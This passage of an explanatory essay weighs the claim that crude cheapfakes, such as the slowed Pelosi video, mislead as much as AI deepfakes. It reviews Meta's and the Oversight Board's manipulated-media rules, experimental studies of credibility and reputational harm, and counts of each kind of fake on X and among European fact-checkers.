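CyberScoop's *Meta's Oversight Board slams company policies for manipulated media* (2024) reported that David Inserra and Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute had warned the Board that extending the removal rule to ordinary edits would be "impossible to handle at scale" and that trolls would abuse it. They favoured labels, though Inserra cautioned that too many could tire users. Representative Adam Schiff had argued that leaving the Biden video up would encourage people to use cheapfakes in the 2024 election. A rule limited to AI does have this weakness, since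 anyone can avoid it by using older tools.

### From removal to labels

In April 2024 Meta conceded that its policy was "too narrow", Mia Sato reported in The Verge. The company said it would put a "Made with AI" label on more video, audio and images from May, when users disclosed using AI or Meta detected standard technical signals of it. Meta later changed the wording to "AI info", according to TechSpot. The labels did little to address Farid's objection, because a clip slowed in an ordinary editing program contains no sign of AI for Meta to detect.

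A separate "High-Risk" label does cover such edits. Meta explained the label to the Board, whose decisions give the most detailed public account of it. Meta can apply it when there are reliable indicators that someone digitally created or altered the media and the result carries a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. Meta also has a "High-Risk AI" version for media made with AI.

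| | Policy of January 2020 | Board's advice, February 2024 | Meta's rule, late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media | Video | Video and audio | Images, video and audio |
| Method | AI only | Any | Any digital creation or alteration |
| Content | Words the person never said | Words or actions | Anything with a high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter |
| Result | Removal | Label | Label, if Meta chooses |

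The last column comes from Meta's *Misinformation*, the standard that now contains the rule. The slowed Pelosi video would probably qualify for a label under it, as a realistic video digitally altered to mislead people about a leading politician. A video with only a false caption would not, because the footage is unaltered. Meta still removes some misinformation, including false claims about how to vote and claims likely to contribute to imminent violence.

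Under this wording, Meta "may" add a label but does not have to, and a case from the Philippines shows why that discretion matters. In March 2025, after the arrest of former president Rodrigo Duterte, a Facebook user shared footage of a protest in Serbia. Someone had added chants of "Duterte", a Filipino patriotic song and the caption "Netherland" to make it look like a rally for him near the International Criminal Court. The original post had about 100,000 views.

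Fact-checkers had already rated similar videos false, but those versions lacked the song, so Meta's matching software did not apply the rating to this one. Meta also did not apply the High-Risk label. It told the Board that it used the label sparingly, only on posts that staff had escalated internally, and mainly when a critical event such as an election was too close for others to correct the record.

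The Oversight Board ruled in November 2025, according to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025). The Board's *Protest Footage Paired With Pro-Duterte Chants* agreed that the post should stay up but said that Meta should have labelled it. It also found the rule "significantly narrower" in practice than its public wording suggested. So Meta had dropped the distinction Farid called bizarre, at least in the rule's public wording, but a cheapfake could still go unlabelled.

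### What happens to a cheapfake in the United States now

In 2025 Meta also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with Community Notes, which lets users add context to posts. Bickert had told Schakowsky in 2020 that Facebook would label cheapfakes even if it did not remove them. Those labels, and the downranking that came with them, depended on fact-checkers' ratings, which Meta no longer has for American posts.

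The High-Risk label triggers a pop-up when someone tries to reshare a post, but it does not downrank the post or stop Meta's algorithms from recommending it. In the Duterte case, Meta temporarily downranked the video without a fact-checker's rating, but only for users outside the United States. If amplification is the main problem, as Farid told Congress, Meta's rules now offer Americans less protection from a slowed-down video than they did in 2019.

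The Oversight Board has turned its attention back to AI. On 10 March 2026 it ruled on a fake video of destruction in Haifa, which was posted during the Israel-Iran war of June 2025 and had more than 700,000 views. In *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts*, the Board said that Meta should have applied a High-Risk AI label, and it asked for a separate standard for AI-generated content. That request is in tension with its 2024 advice to treat deepfakes and cheapfakes alike. The two are compatible if the separate standard covers matters specific to AI, such as watermarks that Meta's own tools could add, while one rule on deception covers all content. The Board's co-chair Khaled Mansour writes in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* that Meta declined to write the separate standard.

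Some Board members wanted Meta to downrank posts with High-Risk AI labels or stop recommending them, which is closer to Farid's position of June 2020. The majority addressed the spread of such content in September, in the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, about a deepfake of a Scottish councillor. It ordered Meta to remove the video as hate speech, but said the video would have deserved only a label if it were just misinformation. It also called for more measures to reduce the spread of deceptive AI content, which would not cover a video slowed in an ordinary editing program.

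## Whether crude fakes do as much harm as deepfakes

Farid's objection to Facebook's rule rested on his claim that the Pelosi video was "at least as misleading" as a deepfake. He had no measurements to support this in 2020, but researchers have since tested parts of it. They have measured whether people believe a crude fake as readily as a deepfake, whether it does as much damage to the person shown, and how often each kind appears online. The answers to these questions differ, so his claim could hold for some kinds of harm but not others.

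### Experiments on reputation and belief

Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, ran an experiment with 2,085 participants on fakes that tied an innocent politician to a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The fakes were either text, videos made with traditional editing, or videos made with AI. The fake videos substantially worsened participants' attitudes and emotions towards the politician and made them less willing to vote for the politician, with no difference between cheapfakes and deepfakes. The text fakes did no such damage.

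This supports Farid on reputations, and because the study used several scandals, the result is less likely to depend on the quirks of one clip. However, the politician was fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinion of them. A single video would probably do less to change people's minds about Pelosi, whether or not its maker used AI.

Dan also found that a journalist's fact check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it, which supports Facebook's preference for labels. However, fact checks did not undo all the harm in a later study led by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, which Petrova (2026) reports on in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*. The deepfakes in that study lowered support for politicians even among viewers who suspected a fake.

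Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, measured belief and reputation in the same experiment. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. All the versions used a real interview in which she spoke about Christian values:

- The authentic version had an accurate caption.
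- The miscaptioned version had the same video under a caption claiming that she admitted only Christian refugees from Ukraine were welcome.
- The cheapfake kept the false caption and added audio from her other interviews, so that she seemed to say that Christian refugees were welcome.
- The deepfake also kept the false caption, but a voice imitator spoke the false statement and an app called Reface matched von der Leyen's lips to it.

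Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how credible the post was, whether von der Leyen favoured Christian refugees, and how much integrity she had. The table gives each fake's difference from the authentic version as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

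| Compared with the authentic video | Miscaptioned | Cheapfake | Deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of credibility | 0.26 | 0.31* | 0.63* |
| Rise in the false belief | 0.23 | 0.44* | 0.30* |
| Fall in her perceived integrity | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30* |

The cheapfake was more credible than the deepfake (d = 0.32), as Farid's claim would predict. It also produced slightly more false belief, while the deepfake did slightly more damage to von der Leyen's image, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in false belief runs from 0.27 points more for the deepfake to 0.74 points more for the cheapfake. So the cheapfake was at most a little less misleading than the deepfake, and it may have been considerably more misleading.

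The deepfake was the least credible version, yet it still left people with a false belief. Weikmann and colleagues found no sign that credibility explained the effect on belief. They suggest that viewers can remember hearing a politician say something even after doubting the source. If slowed footage works the same way, someone could find the Pelosi clip suspicious and still end up believing that she drinks. But the study measured belief by agreement with a single statement, which was very close to the claim participants had just encountered in the fakes.

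In two earlier experiments for *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), Hameleers also found that participants rated political deepfakes as less credible than cheapfakes with a similar anti-immigration message. They rated neither kind of video as more credible than the same message in text.

In a larger study with 5,750 participants, *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that deepfakes were about as credible as false stories told in text or audio. This is evidence against the idea that AI video is especially deceptive, but the study did not include cheapfakes, so it does not test Farid's comparison.

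### How far the experiments go

Few studies have compared cheapfakes with deepfakes. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched for research published up to April 2024 and found 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories or behaviour. Only six compared deepfakes with other formats in a way that could show whether deepfakes were more deceptive, and their results conflicted. Only two of the 22 included a cheapfake. One was Hameleers's, and the other, by Saifuddin Ahmed and Hui Wen Chua, found that people were especially likely to share the deepfake. This finding counts against Farid's view, because a fake that is shared more reaches more people.

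All 22 studies measured their effects immediately, so none could show whether a false impression lasted. It might fade, or it might grow as people forget why they doubted the video, a pattern psychologists call the sleeper effect.

The cheapfakes also differed from the one Farid analysed. Weikmann and colleagues used spliced audio and mentioned slowing only as a technique for others to test. Their fake made von der Leyen appear to state a policy position, whereas the Pelosi video kept her actual words but made her sound drunk. Viewers can check a stated position against a politician's record, but an impression of drunkenness is harder to check without the original recording.

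The biggest problem is that the deepfakes are old. The one in the Austrian study was made with an app and a human imitator, and Weikmann and colleagues call it "decent but not flawless". They cite other experiments in which people found high-quality deepfakes as credible as authentic video. The cheapfake's advantage in credibility has therefore probably shrunk since 2023 and may have disappeared. It is less clear that better deepfakes would mislead more people, because credibility did not explain false belief in the Austrian study.

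Making a damaging deepfake no longer takes much expertise. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an Irish study in which an undergraduate made the deepfakes. The deepfakes reduced people's willingness to vote for the politicians shown, but not consistently more than the same false claims did in text.

### How common each kind is

Before 2025, crude fakes were far more common than deepfakes. Weikmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 20 percent of the Facebook images about American politics contained misinformation, mostly memes, altered photos and pictures taken out of context. Studies of false images about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine also found mainly basic forgeries and miscaptioned pictures.

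The best recent count comes from X, formerly Twitter, where volunteers write Community Notes on posts they consider misleading. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, collected notes from January 2021 to January 2026 and classified about 66,000 on images and 86,000 on videos. They counted a post as viral if it was in the top one percent for likes, reposts and replies that month, then divided each category's share of the viral posts by its share of all the posts. A figure above 1 means that the category makes up a larger share of the viral posts than of all the posts.

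| | Share of images | Share of videos | Viral ratio, images | Viral ratio, videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% | 1.56 | 1.25 |

Whether AI fakes have overtaken crude ones depends on what counts as crude. AI-generated videos outnumber edited videos, a category that would include the slowed Pelosi clip. Edited images outnumber AI-generated images over the whole period. But the number of edited posts has stayed fairly stable, while AI-generated posts have risen, with jumps after the release of new image and video generators. Miscaptioned posts outnumber edited and AI-generated posts combined.

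These shares are approximate because software assigned the categories. In a sample, it agreed with human checkers on 87 percent of the AI-generated videos and 88 percent of the edited ones. The data also leave out fakes that nobody challenged, which could include the most convincing deepfakes and miscaptioned footage that nobody traced.

Farid had complained that Facebook acted only after millions of people had seen the Pelosi video. Delays matter on X too, where AI-generated videos waited a median of 11.3 hours for their first note, compared with 9.8 hours for edited videos and 9.1 for miscaptioned ones. Once someone had written a note, however, volunteers were more likely to reach agreement on the AI-generated videos. They agreed on a note for about 36 percent of them, compared with 30 percent in the other two categories.

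European fact-checkers also see more AI-made material than they used to, though it remains a minority of their work. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of researchers and fact-checking organisations, counts the articles its members publish each month. EDMO (2026) reported that 252 of 1,605 articles in December 2025 concerned AI-made content, a record at the time. EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) put the June 2026 figure at 210 of 1,361, or 15 percent. The remaining articles include false claims made only in text, so these figures cannot show the number of cheapfakes.

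The gap between AI fakes and miscaptioned media is much smaller in a tally by ImageWhisperer, a website that checks images. Its *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 616 claims from the first months of 2026 that used old or out-of-context media, and 503 that used AI-generated images, AI-generated videos or deepfakes. One site's own tally is weaker evidence than the X data, but it fits the upward trend in that data.

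Counting every fake equally can also make AI look more harmful than it is. EDMO attributes the June rise partly to a craze for AI-generated clips of football fans, many of them sexualised. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* that only a fraction of the political deepfakes in circulation are deceptive.

### Miscaptioned footage

The case that crude fakes are still more common therefore rests mostly on miscaptioning, and Farid's statements support only part of it. In the 2019 and 2020 coverage, it was reporters, not Farid, who brought up miscaptioned footage. His phrase "intentionally misleading videos" is broad enough to include it, but the examples he gave were edited videos of Pelosi and Biden. His 2022 article classified "misattribution fakes" as a kind of fake, but that doesn't imply that they are as harmful as deepfakes or a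 bigger problem.

The experiments suggest that miscaptioning may be the weakest of these techniques per post. The false caption on its own did not significantly change what Austrians believed about von der Leyen. *Beyond textual disinformation* (Hameleers and van der Meer, 2026) tested text, AI-generated stills and miscaptioned real video on 982 Americans. Participants found the video more credible than the alternatives for posts about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but not for posts about the disappearance of flight MH370. A weak effect can still add up to a lot of harm if people see such posts often enough. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the total, because the experiments measure the effect of one exposure and the counts do not record how many viewers were persuaded.

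The kind of forensic analysis Farid is known for also fails on miscaptioned footage, because the footage itself has not been changed. In June 2026, social media users shared videos that supposedly showed protests in Albania against a property development by Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law. The Croatian fact-checking site Faktograf established that the videos were unaltered footage of football fans in Poland and Spain.

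A fact-checker has to find out where the footage came from, for example by searching for an earlier copy. *COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) automated part of this work. Its software takes an image and two captions that have appeared with it, and matches each caption to the object it describes. If both captions describe the same object but have different meanings, the software flags the image as out of context. It was right about 85 percent of the time on a test set of 1,700 images. But it needs a second caption to compare, and it cannot tell which caption is true.

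Farid has also long supported attaching a record of origin to a file when someone creates it. He suggested signed recordings for political candidates in 2019, and in 2024 he recommended an industry standard for recording where digital content comes from. If such a record included the time and place of filming and stayed with the video, it could expose a false caption, but this would not help with footage that has no record.

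### Farid's emphasis since 2024

Farid's November 2024 testimony to a Senate committee, *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, listed conspiracy theories that had spread widely. One was that Bill Gates planned to use COVID-19 vaccination to implant tracking microchips, which 28 percent of Americans believed in May 2020. Farid wrote that disinformation campaigns had so far taken hold without visual "evidence", and that deepfakes would probably be an "accelerant". This is consistent with his view in 2019 that people's willingness to believe the worst mattered more than the sophistication of the fake. It also implies that many falsehoods can spread without a cheapfake or a deepfake.

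Most of the testimony concerned harms that slowed or spliced footage could hardly cause. Criminals in Hong Kong had used deepfakes to pose as a company's chief financial officer on a video call, and an employee paid them $25 million. AI also lets abusers create sexually explicit images of a person from a single photo. These cases do not refute Farid's 2020 comparison, which was about political videos, but they are a strong reason to worry more about deepfakes overall.

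Farid thought the most pernicious effect of deepfakes might be the "liar's dividend", meaning people can dismiss real recordings as fake. His example was a lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash, in which Elon Musk's lawyers argued that a recording of Musk praising the car's self-driving might be a deepfake. The judge rejected the argument. Barari and colleagues found that viewers often took authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from the viewer's own party in a scandal. It is harder to dismiss a real recording as a cheapfake, because a slowed or cut video usually has an original that others can produce.

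In *Mitigating the harms of manipulated media* (2025), Farid wrote that "cheapfakes and deepfakes supercharge the spread of lies and conspiracies". In July 2026 he told the radio programme Here & Now that he no longer trusted his own eyes and that deepfakes were evading tools he had built to catch them (*He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, 2026).

Farid's views seem to have changed less than the technology. He already took deepfakes seriously in 2019, and he has not withdrawn his argument about crude fakes in these later statements. In 2020 he was comparing crude fakes with the deepfakes of that time, which were harder to make and easier to spot than later ones.

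Farid's company gives him a commercial reason to stress deepfakes, but others have also found that detection is getting harder. Chrysidis and colleagues, at a Greek research centre, tested specialised detectors and general AI models on images from X and found that both became steadily worse at telling AI-generated images from real ones as the generators improved.
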